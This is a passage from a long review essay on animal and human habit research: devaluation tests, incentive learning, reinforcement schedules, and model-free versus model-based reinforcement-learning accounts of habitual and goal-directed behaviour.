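The first two rows are the most informative. Both groups had the same lever training and were equally free of thirst at the test. The only planned difference was that one group had drunk the solution when not thirsty, before ever pressing the lever. That group pressed at 40% of its earlier level, and the other pressed at 107%. The rats in the third row had the same early experience but pressed normally when they were thirsty, so the experience had not simply put rats off the solution permanently.

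In the rewarded test, when the rats were receiving the solution again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training level, than the thirsty rats. The raw pressing rates differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The solution was therefore worth less to rats that were not thirsty, but those in the second row had not taken this into account while pressing in extinction.

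Each group had only eight rats, and the figure of 107% is odd. If the rats in that group were still using the value they had learned when thirsty, they should have pressed about as much as the thirsty rats, whose figures were 53% and 66%. They pressed much more, though the difference in the number of presses fell just short of significance. The significant test compared the first row with the other three combined, and the second row raises their average. The experiment on its own is decent evidence that the rats needed to taste the solution, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

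Lopez and colleagues reported a better-controlled experiment in the same paper. They let 36 rats drink one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then trained them, while thirsty, to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they reduced the action that had earned the solution they had first drunk while not thirsty more than they reduced the other action. All the rats were equally thirsty at the test, and the box was associated with both solutions, so neither general drive nor excitement about the box explains the difference.

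The effect also works in the other direction. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats to press a lever for a solution while they had plenty of water, then tested some of them when thirsty. Four of the 32 rats never learned to press, which left seven in each group. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. When pressing produced the solution again, thirsty rats worked equally hard for it whether or not they had that experience, so the experience had not made the solution a more powerful reward in general.

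### Two ways for hunger to affect behaviour

In simplified form, an action's value to the rat is

$$Q(\text{press}) = P(\text{drink} \mid \text{press}) \times V(\text{drink}, m),$$

where $P$ is how likely a press is to produce the drink and $V(\text{drink}, m)$ is what the rat has learned the drink is worth in bodily state $m$. Suppose the rat has a 10% chance of getting the drink from a press, and the drink is worth 1 when it is thirsty and 0.3 when it is not. A rat that has drunk it in both states gives pressing a value of 0.1 when thirsty and 0.03 otherwise. A rat that has only ever drunk it while thirsty has nothing to put in place of the 1, so it goes on giving pressing a value of 0.1 after it has had enough water.

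Tolman had suggested something close to this in 1949. He used "cathexis" for an attachment between a need and a particular object that satisfies it, and thought an animal acquires this attachment by consuming the object while in need.

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, argue that this is only one of two ways hunger or thirst affects what an animal does. The other is through Pavlovian signals. How strongly a signal for food excites an animal depends on whether the animal is hungry now, even if it has never eaten that food while hungry.

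Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an example of the Pavlovian route in 2013. Their rats learned that the appearance of one lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea into the mouth. The rats hated the water and shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to give the rats a severe need for salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state.

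The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* opens with this result because it seems to contradict incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine's distinction could reconcile the two. The salt lever only signaled the squirt, and nothing the rats did to the lever affected it. Their attraction to the lever could therefore change as soon as their need for salt did, while an action performed to get salt might have stayed the same until they had tasted salt while they needed it.

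If this is right, it complicates the usual reading of the devaluation test. Behaviour that changes immediately after a change in hunger or thirst may be Pavlovian, and goal-directed actions may change more slowly.

### One bout of sickness

Incentive learning is more surprising for sickness than for hunger and thirst, because a rat that was violently ill after a sweet drink would seem to have all the information it needs to stop working for it. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson compared two explanations of what happens to such a rat. In the first, the drink becomes a signal for illness, so a single pairing should be enough to make the rat stop working for the drink. In the second, which they based on John Garcia's work on taste aversion, the illness leaves a hidden link between the taste and nausea, and the rat finds out that it dislikes the drink only when it tastes it again and feels disgusted.

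Researchers let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride either immediately or after a delay. The delayed injection made the rats just as ill, but they were unlikely to associate the illness with the sugar. In the extinction test, the immediate injection reduced pressing only in rats that had tasted the solution again between the illness and the test. Balleine and colleagues (2005) report that several experiments of this kind produced the same result.

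Rescorla then reported the opposite result in papers from 1992 and 1994. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain for different outcomes, then paired one outcome with illness once. Although the rats did not taste that outcome again, they performed the action that had produced it less often.

A difference in the apparatus may explain the disagreement. In Balleine and Dickinson's boxes, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a flap to reach the tray. After one pairing of the sugar with illness, the rats pushed the flap less, even when they had not tasted the sugar again and still pressed the lever as much as before. Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so pressing or pulling was the last thing his rats did before going to the tray. Perhaps the aversion reduces the last action before the food immediately, but reduces earlier actions only after the rat tastes the food again.

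Balleine and colleagues tested this by making 16 thirsty rats perform two actions in a fixed order, with no flap on the tray. Half the rats had to pull the chain and then press the lever, and the others did the reverse. They practised for water over 15 sessions and then performed the sequence for sugar solution in one session, during which they performed each action between five and seven times a minute. They had also learned the order, since they were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, whereas performing the second did not predict when they would perform the first.

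Eight of the rats received lithium chloride straight after the sugar session and eight received it six hours later. The next day, in extinction, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected straight away performed the second much less often than the others. When the sequence later produced sugar again, those rats quickly cut back on both actions.

In a second experiment, all 16 rats received the injection straight after the sugar session. The next day, the experimenters removed the lever and chain and gave half the rats 30 small helpings of sugar solution and the other half water. In the extinction test, the rats that had tasted the sugar performed the first action less than those that had drunk water. Both groups performed the second action at about the same low rate. In a later session with sugar, the groups did not differ in how much they disliked it,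 so the extra tasting had probably not just strengthened the aversion.

The first action therefore depended on the sugar's value. The rats tasted the sugar in a box with no lever or chain, so the taste could not have taught them anything new about either action. The first experiment alone could be misread as showing that they performed the first action out of habit.

Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that Pavlovian signals strengthen the second action, an effect that sickness removes at once, while the first action relies on a learned value. This explanation has some independent support. Corbit and Balleine found in 2003 that a separately trained signal for food made rats perform the second action of a sequence more often but did not affect the first. In an earlier study with Muir, they damaged two neighbouring parts of the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region important for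 motivation. Damage to the outer part removed the influence of food signals on pressing but left the effect of devaluation by satiety intact, while damage to the core had the opposite effects.

But the 2005 results also fit an explanation with only one kind of expectation. The last action might remind the rat of the most vivid features of the sugar, such as its sweetness, and the earlier action only of its fainter ones. If sickness makes the vivid features disgusting first, the rat will immediately perform the last action less often. When the rat tastes the sugar again, it experiences the fainter features together with the disgusting ones, so the fainter features become unpleasant too and the rat also performs the earlier action less often.

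If a food signal caused the drop in responding in Rescorla's rats, a two-action experiment can produce a selective effect without showing that the rats knew what their actions did. Pairing the food with sickness once and then testing rats with the two-way lever would be a more direct way to find out whether it did.

### Goal-directed but out of date

A rat can thus fail a devaluation test for two reasons. It may press out of habit, regardless of how much it values the food, or it may press because it expects the food and still gives it its old value. (Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson later made this kind of dependence on a desire one of their criteria for intentional action.) In the second case, the rat is like someone who orders a favourite dish after a long illness because they want it, then discovers at the first mouthful that they can no longer stand it.

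A rat that keeps pressing in extinction may be acting out of habit, or it may not yet have learned that the food is now aversive. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by letting the rat eat the food away from the lever and then testing it again. If pressing falls before it has earned the rat any more food, the rat must already have known what pressing produced. If pressing does not fall, habit becomes a more plausible explanation.

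This makes incentive learning a better explanation for a failed test than the one Tolman's supporters gave, that a very thirsty rat does not notice food. They had no separate way to check whether the rat had noticed. Incentive learning predicts which rats will fail and that a particular experience will change the result. But it applies only to animals that lack that experience. If Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats had often eaten the same food when hungry, incentive learning would not explain why they kept going to the water.

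A rat's refusal of the devalued food is limited evidence that the rat knew the food was aversive when it pressed the lever, because it may have learned this only on tasting the food again. If the experimenter offers the food before the lever test, the offer itself gives the rat the tasting experience it may have lacked. If the experimenter offers it afterwards, a refusal shows how the rat values the food when tasting it, but not what value the rat was using while it pressed.

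## Whether repetition turns an action into a habit

Adams and Dickinson's rats had little practice pressing the lever when they passed the devaluation test in 1981. Rats with much more practice might have failed it, since in the stimulus-response account every reward strengthens the link between the box and the press. In 1982, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500, then gave them an aversion to the pellets. In extinction, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewarded presses but had no detectable effect on those with 500.

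This result is the main source of the claim that overtraining (training continued long after the animal has learned the action) produces habits. But a rat that has earned 500 pellets has also eaten them, and animals are slower to develop an aversion to a familiar food, so it matters that both groups reject the pellets.

Overtrained rats might also keep pressing because, without incentive learning, they still give the food its old value. Dickinson and his colleagues tested this by changing the rats' hunger instead of making them sick. In their first attempts, eating the pellets while not hungry did not reliably affect how overtrained rats later pressed in that state. It did affect their pressing when they were allowed to eat more of the pellets while not hungry. Even after long training, these rats took account of the food's value once they had enough experience to learn it.

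### Paying by the press or by the clock

How an animal earns its rewards also matters, as Holman's results suggested. Holman's rats worked on an interval schedule, which rewards the first press after a certain time. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of presses. If the ratio schedule is random, each press has the same chance of being rewarded, however long the rat has waited. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare a ratio schedule to foraging from a source that never runs out, and an interval schedule to collecting nectar, which takes time to replenish.

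If a rat presses $B$ times a minute and earns $Y$ rewards a minute, a ratio schedule gives

$$Y = nB,$$

where $n$ is the chance that a press produces a reward. For an interval schedule, a common approximation is

$$Y = \frac{B}{tB + a},$$

where $t$ is the average interval and $a$ depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. Suppose $n$ is 1/6, $t$ is half a minute and $a$ is 1. At 10 presses a minute, both schedules yield about 1.7 rewards a minute. At 20 presses a minute, the ratio schedule yields twice as much, 3.3, but the interval schedule only 1.8.

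Dickinson and his colleagues compared interval and ratio schedules in 1983. They trained one group of rats on an interval schedule and another on a ratio schedule, which they set so that each press was equally likely to be rewarded in both groups. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group. They then matched the number of rewards per minute instead and got the same result. The difference therefore does not come from how likely a press is to be rewarded or how fast the rewards arrive.

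In 1985, Dickinson proposed that the amount of training matters only indirectly. In his view, an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a connection between how fast it responds and how much it earns. Interval schedules make that connection weak from the start. Overtraining can keep a rat from experiencing it even on a ratio schedule, because a practised rat presses at a high, steady rate and so rarely learns what happens when it slows down.

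Interval schedules also reward waiting, since a longer pause makes the next press more likely to produce food. An experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), which Perez and Dickinson describe, suggests that this is not why these schedules produce habits. One group of rats could press either of two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Another group had a single lever for one of the foods and received the other free at the same rate. After the same amount of training, devaluation still reduced pressing in the two-lever rats, even when only one lever was present at the test. The single-lever rats pressed equally often whichever food the experimenters had devalued. Waiting improved the chance of reward equally in both groups, but a rat with two levers keeps leaving one to press the other, so it continues to experience periods when it neither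 presses a lever nor gets that lever's food.

The same animal can press the same lever as a goal-directed action in one setting and as a habit in another. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Gremel and Costa (2013) in which mice pressed a lever for the same food on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. Their pressing depended on the food's value in the first setting but not in the second. The mice could therefore still act for an outcome after long training, and their pressing was habitual only in the second setting.

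### What overtrained animals still know

Studies of brain damage suggest that goal-directed control and habit depend on different regions. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) gave rats brief training on one action and extended training on another, each for a different food. In healthy rats, devaluation reduced only the action with brief training. Devaluation reduced both actions in rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain. After damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex, it reduced neither. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) found that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deeper in the brain, also kept rats sensitive to devaluation after training that made healthy rats insensitive.

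In both studies, however, the experimenters damaged the brain before training, so the rats may never have formed the habit. We therefore cannot tell from their behaviour whether rats with a habit still know about the outcome but don't act on it. Testing this requires letting the habit form and then switching the region off. Coutureau and Killcross did this in a separate experiment, also from 2003, by injecting a drug that temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex of overtrained rats just before the test. These rats pressed less for a devalued food, while overtrained rats without the drug did not.

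The head-fixed mice that pressed for flavoured Ensure provide newer evidence of the same kind. Some of the 27 mice trained for two days on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and the others trained for seven. After drinking the flavour they had worked for, the two-day mice pressed less, but the seven-day mice did not. The experimenters also ran an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The seven-day mice kept pressing and so received fewer drinks than the others.

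The researchers repeated the tests with 39 mice, some of which had a receptor in the dorsolateral striatum that let an injected drug silence neurons there. All the mice received the drug, so its other effects could not explain a difference between mice with and without the receptor. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that silencing made the overtrained mice behave much like those with brief training in both tests. The evidence is stronger for the omission test, where the statistical test of whether silencing cancelled the effect of overtraining gave $p = 0.0014$ for pressing, compared with $p = 0.048$ for the share of presses made on the devalued day.

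If an overtrained mouse presses less for the devalued flavour as soon as the drug takes effect, it must already know what the lever produces, because it has had no further training. Failing a devaluation test therefore does not show that an animal has forgotten the outcome or never learned about it.

In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reviews experiments from his own laboratory. He reports that moving a rat to a different box or giving it unexpected food can restore goal-directed control, as brain manipulations can. He concludes that a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. This complicates the devaluation test, because the treatment that devalues the food may also change the context. Watson and colleagues note that a full stomach might be enough to bring a habitual action back under goal-directed control.

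### A thousand rewards without a habit

Some animals stay sensitive to devaluation after far more training than Adams's rats had. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022), in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, trained rats to press a lever for alcohol and tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Before each test, the rats drank either alcohol or a weak sugar solution for 45 minutes. At both stages, they pressed much less after drinking alcohol than after drinking the sugar solution. Alcohol can also make rats drowsy, which could reduce pressing, but the drop was similar with alcohol of half the strength.

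The ratio schedule may explain part of this, since the rats had to press three times on average for each drink. But their levers also withdrew after each reward and reappeared to start the next trial, which in other experiments quickly produces insensitivity. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats earned food with their fifth press each time the lever appeared. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session and insensitive by the sixth, whereas the rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive after a hundred sessions.

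Bouton and his colleagues also found that the number of rewarded presses did not by itself determine whether rats formed a habit. They trained rats to press a lever only during a 30-second tone, when presses earned food on an interval schedule. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less once the food had become aversive. Rats that could press throughout a session had formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses.

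The rats earned food in only about half of the 30-second tones. The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which rats earned at least one pellet in every tone, and kept the number of rewarded presses the same. Only the rats rewarded in every tone became insensitive to devaluation. Bouton's explanation is that animals attend less to what they are doing when the reward is predictable, and that an action they no longer attend to becomes a habit. His result is hard to reconcile with Dickinson's theory, because all these rats experienced a strong connection between pressing and reward, and yet some formed a habit. They pressed and earned food during the tone, and pressed little and earned none outside it.

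Bouton's theory also has an exception. When the signal was the appearance of the lever instead of a tone, rats formed a habit whether every trial brought a reward or only half of them did. He suggests that a lever is a more conspicuous signal, but does not claim to fully understand the difference.

Giving an animal two actions for two outcomes often prevents habits too, as it did with Kosaki and Dickinson's rats. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Colwill and Rescorla, 1985) reached the same conclusion much earlier. But there are exceptions. In *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control*, rats learned to press one lever after a two-second signal and another after an eight-second signal, and each lever produced a different food. After overtraining, they became insensitive to devaluation. In *The Differential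 Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice had a different lever for each of two rewards, and devaluing one reward selectively reduced pressing on its lever only after short training. The signals may explain the first exception. When a signal determines which lever will produce food, the rat no longer has to choose between the foods, and each signal can come to trigger one response.

Comparing brief with extended training also assumes that animals are goal-directed at first. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days on an interval schedule, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats with 8 days of training. The rats with 2 days had barely learned the task, so it is hard to call them habitual. The rats with 16 days were presumably insensitive to devaluation for a different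 reason. Repetition can make an animal less sensitive to an outcome's value, but the number of rewarded presses alone does not predict when this will happen.

### Three days of training for people

The main evidence that overtraining produces habits in people comes from one small experiment. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had people in a brain scanner press keys for two snacks, each signalled by a different abstract picture. Participants could press as often as they liked. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. In the test, the people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

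de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. If Tricomi's effect was as large as it looked, eight people in each group would have been enough to find it. They planned for at least 24, because small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

Their first experiment used electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned 74 students of a shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a left pedal within three-quarters of a second. A rectangle on the right warned of a shock to the other wrist, and one in the middle meant that no shock would come. One group saw each rectangle twice before the test and the other saw each 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students it was safe. A student with a strong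 habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but the students with more training were no more likely to press it than those with less.

The second experiment used the same kind of task with a loud noise in place of the shock, and again longer training did not produce stronger habits. The third used a game, the slips-of-action task, in which a picture of a banana might mean that pressing the right key earns a coconut, which is worth points. The experimenters later announce that earning some fruits now subtracts points, and players must decide quickly whether to respond to each picture. Longer training made people describe their responses as slightly more automatic, but they did not press more often for fruits that had lost their value. The last two experiments were independent attempts to repeat Tricomi's study with her task, and neither found the effect of training.

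The shock experiment is weak evidence against habits in general, since 33 presses is far fewer than the 100 after which Adams's rats were still goal-directed. The two failures to repeat Tricomi's result with her own task are harder to dismiss, and two later studies also failed to repeat it. Pool and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment at several sites. Gera and colleagues tested people in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of the scanner had helped to produce habits.

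Both groups then looked at how individuals differed. In Pool's sample, about a third of the participants pressed less for the snack they had eaten, while about two thirds pressed equally often for both snacks. Pool and colleagues concluded that one day of the task was enough to produce habits in most people, so the other two days could make little difference. They also found that people who reported more worry and discontent were more likely to ignore the change in value.

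### People who still wanted the snack

If someone keeps pressing for a snack after eating a lot of it, a simpler explanation than habit is that they still want it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that participants did not have to eat the snacks they earned during the test. Some might have wanted to take them home, or thought that the experimenter expected them to earn as many as possible. Others might have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or in a hurry, or kept pressing because there was nothing else to do. All of them would appear to be acting out of habit, although most would be pressing for a reason.

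Researchers usually check a devaluation by asking people to rate the food before and after, and treat it as successful if the average rating falls. But the average can fall even when some people like the food as much as before. In Gera's data, the less a person's liking for the snack fell, the more habitual their pressing appeared.

To remove most of these alternatives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. They recruited 123 students and excluded 16 who had not learned which picture went with which outcome, because someone who didn't know this might also ignore a devaluation. Of the remaining 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Both outcomes were worth money during training. Before the test, the experimenters changed one of them so that students would lose money by earning it. Students then had little reason to keep pressing for that outcome, while the other kept its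 full value. With snacks, a person who is full of one may want the other less too.

The amount of training again made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but the best statistical description still had two groups. Most people now responded in a goal-directed way, and the minority who seemed habitual were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss. The researchers also reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data and found that apparent habits there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. They did not find the link with stress.

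This makes it very doubtful that two thirds of Pool's participants formed a habit in a day. It remains possible, because a person with a weak habit might override it when pressing costs money but not bother when pressing only earns an unwanted snack. In that case, too, habits would seem to disappear as the devaluation became stronger. But the paper gives a good argument against this reading. If one day of practice produces a habit, three days should produce a stronger one, and a usable test should detect the difference. The paper's own finding that training had no effect is also a null result, though the sample was large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect.

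People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tasks, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that they form habits too easily. De Wit and colleagues think their own failures to produce habits through more training support a different explanation, that these patients have difficulty controlling actions according to their goals. If the amount of training doesn't affect performance on a task, poor performance on it is weak evidence that patients form habits too easily.

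### Less time to think

People do have habits outside the laboratory, as the cinema-goers who finished their stale popcorn suggest. Experimenters rarely produce them, perhaps partly because people in a devaluation test have time to stop themselves. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. Participants practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, and then the experimenters changed the correct key for some of them. A rhythm of tones signalled exactly when to press, and the symbol appeared at varying times before that moment. People with long practice often pressed the old key when they had only a few hundred milliseconds to prepare, but they pressed the new key when they had longer.

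This is good evidence that practice creates a response that a person needs time to override. It is not a devaluation test, though, because the experiment changed which key was correct but kept the value of a correct press the same. Pressing the old key therefore doesn't show that a person would keep working for something they no longer want.

Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, combined time pressure with changes in value in both directions. Participants played a game in which vans and scooters carried four kinds of ice cream. At the start of each round, they learned which two kinds would earn points and which would lose them. A vehicle then appeared, and they had 600 milliseconds to press the spacebar if they wanted what it carried. Players had to know what each vehicle carried, whereas in the slips-of-action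 task every fruit is valuable during training, so players can do well without learning which fruit they are earning. The valuable ice creams changed from round to round, but the game was arranged so that each vehicle always required the same response during training.

In the test, half the vehicles called for the opposite response from the one learned in training, because their ice cream had lost or gained value. Players should now hold back both for ice cream that has lost its value and for ice cream that was never worth collecting. Someone who carelessly presses at everything will make mistakes with both. If mistakes are more common for the ice cream that used to be worth collecting, the practised response is the more likely cause. The gains in value allow a similar comparison among vehicles that call for a press. Someone who has learned to ignore a vehicle should be slow to start pressing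 for it, and a general tendency to press too much cannot explain that delay.

In two experiments, the first with 28 people after exclusions, players did worse when an outcome's value had changed, whether it had risen or fallen. This is evidence that the vehicles had come to control their responses, and it does not depend on finding no difference between a wanted and an unwanted outcome. But more practice did not make the players less flexible. In the first experiment, some vehicles appeared three times as often as others, and players said their responses to those vehicles felt more automatic, yet they adjusted to changes in value just as well. In the second experiment, with longer training, players who described their presses as more automatic did make more slips when an ice cream lost its value. But this is a difference between people, some of whom may be more inclined than others both to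 respond without thinking and to notice that they do.

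## Stored values against computed values

Long training can make a rat's lever pressing insensitive to the food's value, but training with a second lever that delivers a different food often prevents this. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that both effects arise because the brain contains a model-free learner, which stores action values, and a model-based learner, which computes them. In their account, behavior is habitual when the model-free learner is in control and goal-directed when the model-based learner is.

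In Thorndike's theory, a habit is a link between a stimulus and a response, and it involves no expectation. A habit based on a stored value does involve an expectation, but a very limited one. The value is a single number for how much reward will eventually follow, and it doesn't specify whether that reward is food or water.

### Two learners in a small maze

A standard model-free method is temporal-difference learning. After each action, the agent compares the value it had stored for that action with a better-informed estimate, then corrects the stored value by part of the difference. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, use this form:

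$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest stored value of any action $a'$ available in $s'$. As before, $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The prediction error $\delta$ is positive when things go better than the stored value implied and negative when they go worse. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

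A model-based learner calculates $Q$ afresh when it has to choose. Daw, Niv and Dayan write the calculation as

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(s) & \text{if the trial ends in } s, \\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The agent finds the value of each next state by applying the same equation again, repeating this until it reaches a state where the trial ends. There it uses $R(s)$, the probability of reward in that state. In this model, that probability represents how much the animal wants the outcome.

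Suppose that going Left from a starting point leads to room A, which contains food worth 1, and going Right leads to room B, which contains water worth 0.5. Neither learner discounts later rewards, so $\gamma = 1$. The model-free learner begins with every value at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5. Its first trip Left leaves the value of Left at 0, because the value of room A is still 0. Eating there raises the value of eating in room A to 0.5. The second trip then raises the value of Left to 0.25, half of room A's new value. After many trips to both rooms, Left is worth 1 and Right is worth 0.5.

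The experimenter now makes the food worthless, carries the agent to room A and lets it eat until it has learned this. Both learners now correctly value eating in room A at 0. Back at the start, the model-free learner still has 1 stored for Left and 0.5 for Right, because it has not gone Left since the food changed, so it goes Left. The model-based learner works out that Left leads to room A, where the food is worth 0, and that Right leads to water worth 0.5, so it goes Right.

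The model-free learner can correct its mistake only by repeating it. When it enters room A, the prediction error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, so the value of Left falls to 0.5, equal to that of Right. Another trip lowers it to 0.25, and the learner then prefers Right. This happens even if the experimenter has emptied room A, because the learner has already stored a low value for that room. An extinction test in a maze therefore does not stop a model-free learner from adjusting, and only the first choice cleanly separates the two learners. The problem is smaller in a lever box. No pellet drops during extinction, so the rat never reaches the state whose value has changed, and pressing loses value at the same rate whether or not the food has been devalued.

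### Which learner takes control

A purely model-free rat would fail a devaluation test however briefly it had trained, and a purely model-based rat would always pass. To explain why overtraining matters, Daw, Niv and Dayan needed both learners and a rule for choosing between them. Each of their learners keeps a probability distribution over what an action's value might be. The agent relies on the learner whose distribution has the smaller variance:

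$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_{\text{MB}}(s,a) & \text{if } \sigma^2_{\text{MB}}(s,a) < \sigma^2_{\text{MF}}(s,a), \\ \bar{Q}_{\text{MF}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

MB and MF stand for the model-based and model-free learners, $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of a learner's distribution over that action's value, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The variance measures the learner's uncertainty about the value, not randomness in the reward. If a lever delivers a reward half the time and the agent knows this, the lever's value is not uncertain.

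Early in training, the model-based learner's value estimates are more certain, because it can use each new experience immediately to evaluate every action. The model-free learner passes value back one step at a time, so the first meal in room A did not change its value for Left. But searching through possible futures is demanding, a real brain has to take short cuts, and each step of the search adds some error even after long practice. Looking up a stored value adds almost none. Both learners also give less weight to old experience because the world may change, so their estimates never become completely certain.

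Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated a rat that presses a lever and then visits the food tray. The model-based learner controlled pressing at first. With more training, the model-free learner took over, and devaluation no longer affected pressing. Visiting the tray stayed under model-based control because it is one step closer to the food and needs less search. When the simulated rat could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, both actions also stayed under model-based control because it had less experience of each.

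The simulations reproduce Adams's overtraining result and the usual effect of a second action. The evidence on tray visits is weaker because, in the experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan use, the effect was significant only when the healthy rats were pooled with two groups of brain-damaged rats. Daw, Niv and Dayan also tried to match the general pattern of results, not the numbers. Their simulated rats work in separate trials, so the simulations do not explain why interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules with the same rate of reward.

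The theory also explains incentive learning in a new way. Dickinson and Balleine think that when a rat's motivational state changes, it must taste a food again to learn what the food is now worth. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that tasting makes the model-based learner more certain, which allows it to take control. Rats that keep pressing for a drink they have only tasted while thirsty would then be pressing out of habit, not because they overvalue the drink. Rats with damage to the model-free system should adjust without tasting the drink if Daw, Niv and Dayan are right, but should still need to taste it if Dickinson and Balleine are right.

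Keramati and colleagues propose a different rule, based mainly on the time planning takes. They assume that the model-based learner computes the true values, but slowly. The agent plans only if the expected benefit of knowing an action's exact value exceeds the reward it would lose by waiting, which is its average reward rate times the planning time. A rat that earns two pellets a minute and needs three seconds to plan would lose a tenth of a pellet. The benefit is greatest when the stored values of two actions are uncertain and close together, because an exact value might then reverse the choice.

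This rule explains habits after overtraining, since stored values become more certain with practice. It also explains why a rat with two equally good actions keeps planning, because their values stay close together. Rats often pause at maze junctions and look from one path to the other, and they do so less after long training, which gives the rule some support. The two theories could make different predictions for a box where one lever earns a much better food than the other. Keramati's agent would gain little from planning there, but the rat's experience would still be split between two actions, which favours planning in Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory.

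### The two-step task

A devaluation test measures control after learning, usually only once. To follow both kinds of learning from choice to choice, Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people play a 201-round game in a brain scanner (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). In each round, players chose between two options, which took them to one of two second screens, where they chose again and either won money or did not.

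The first options are called X and Y here, and the second screens pink and blue. X led to pink 70% of the time and to blue otherwise, Y did the reverse, and these odds never changed. Players knew that each option usually led to one of the screens, but had to find out which. On the second screens, each option's chance of paying out drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players always had more to learn.

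The two learners respond differently when a player chooses X, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. A learner that simply repeats what has paid off becomes more likely to choose X. A model-based learner raises its estimate of blue, and Y is the better way to get there. Suppose the best option on each screen was worth 0.5 and the win raises the one on blue to 0.6. The new values are

$$Q(X) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53,$$

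$$Q(Y) = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57,$$

so the model-based learner now prefers Y.

This gives each player two scores. The model-free score is how much a win makes the player repeat the first choice, whichever screen came up. The model-based score is how much that effect depends on whether the screen was the usual one for that choice. The group showed both effects clearly. Daw and colleagues also fitted a model in which players mix the two kinds of value,

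$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{MB}} + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{MF}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the model-based value. The median weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

The brain scans gave less support to the idea of two separate learners. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, reflected a mixture of both kinds of value. The model-based share was larger in players whose choices relied more on model-based values. Daw and colleagues raise the possibility that the model-based system trains the model-free one. A person could then plan a response, store it, and later carry it out without planning.

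The two-step game has been presented as a continual version of a devaluation test, because the value of reaching each second screen keeps changing. But only the chance of winning money changes. The money keeps its value, and players go on winning it throughout. The model-based score therefore measures whether people use what they know about the transitions between screens when they learn from a win or a loss. Someone could do this well and still keep working for a reward they no longer want.

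### Model-free learners that look like planners

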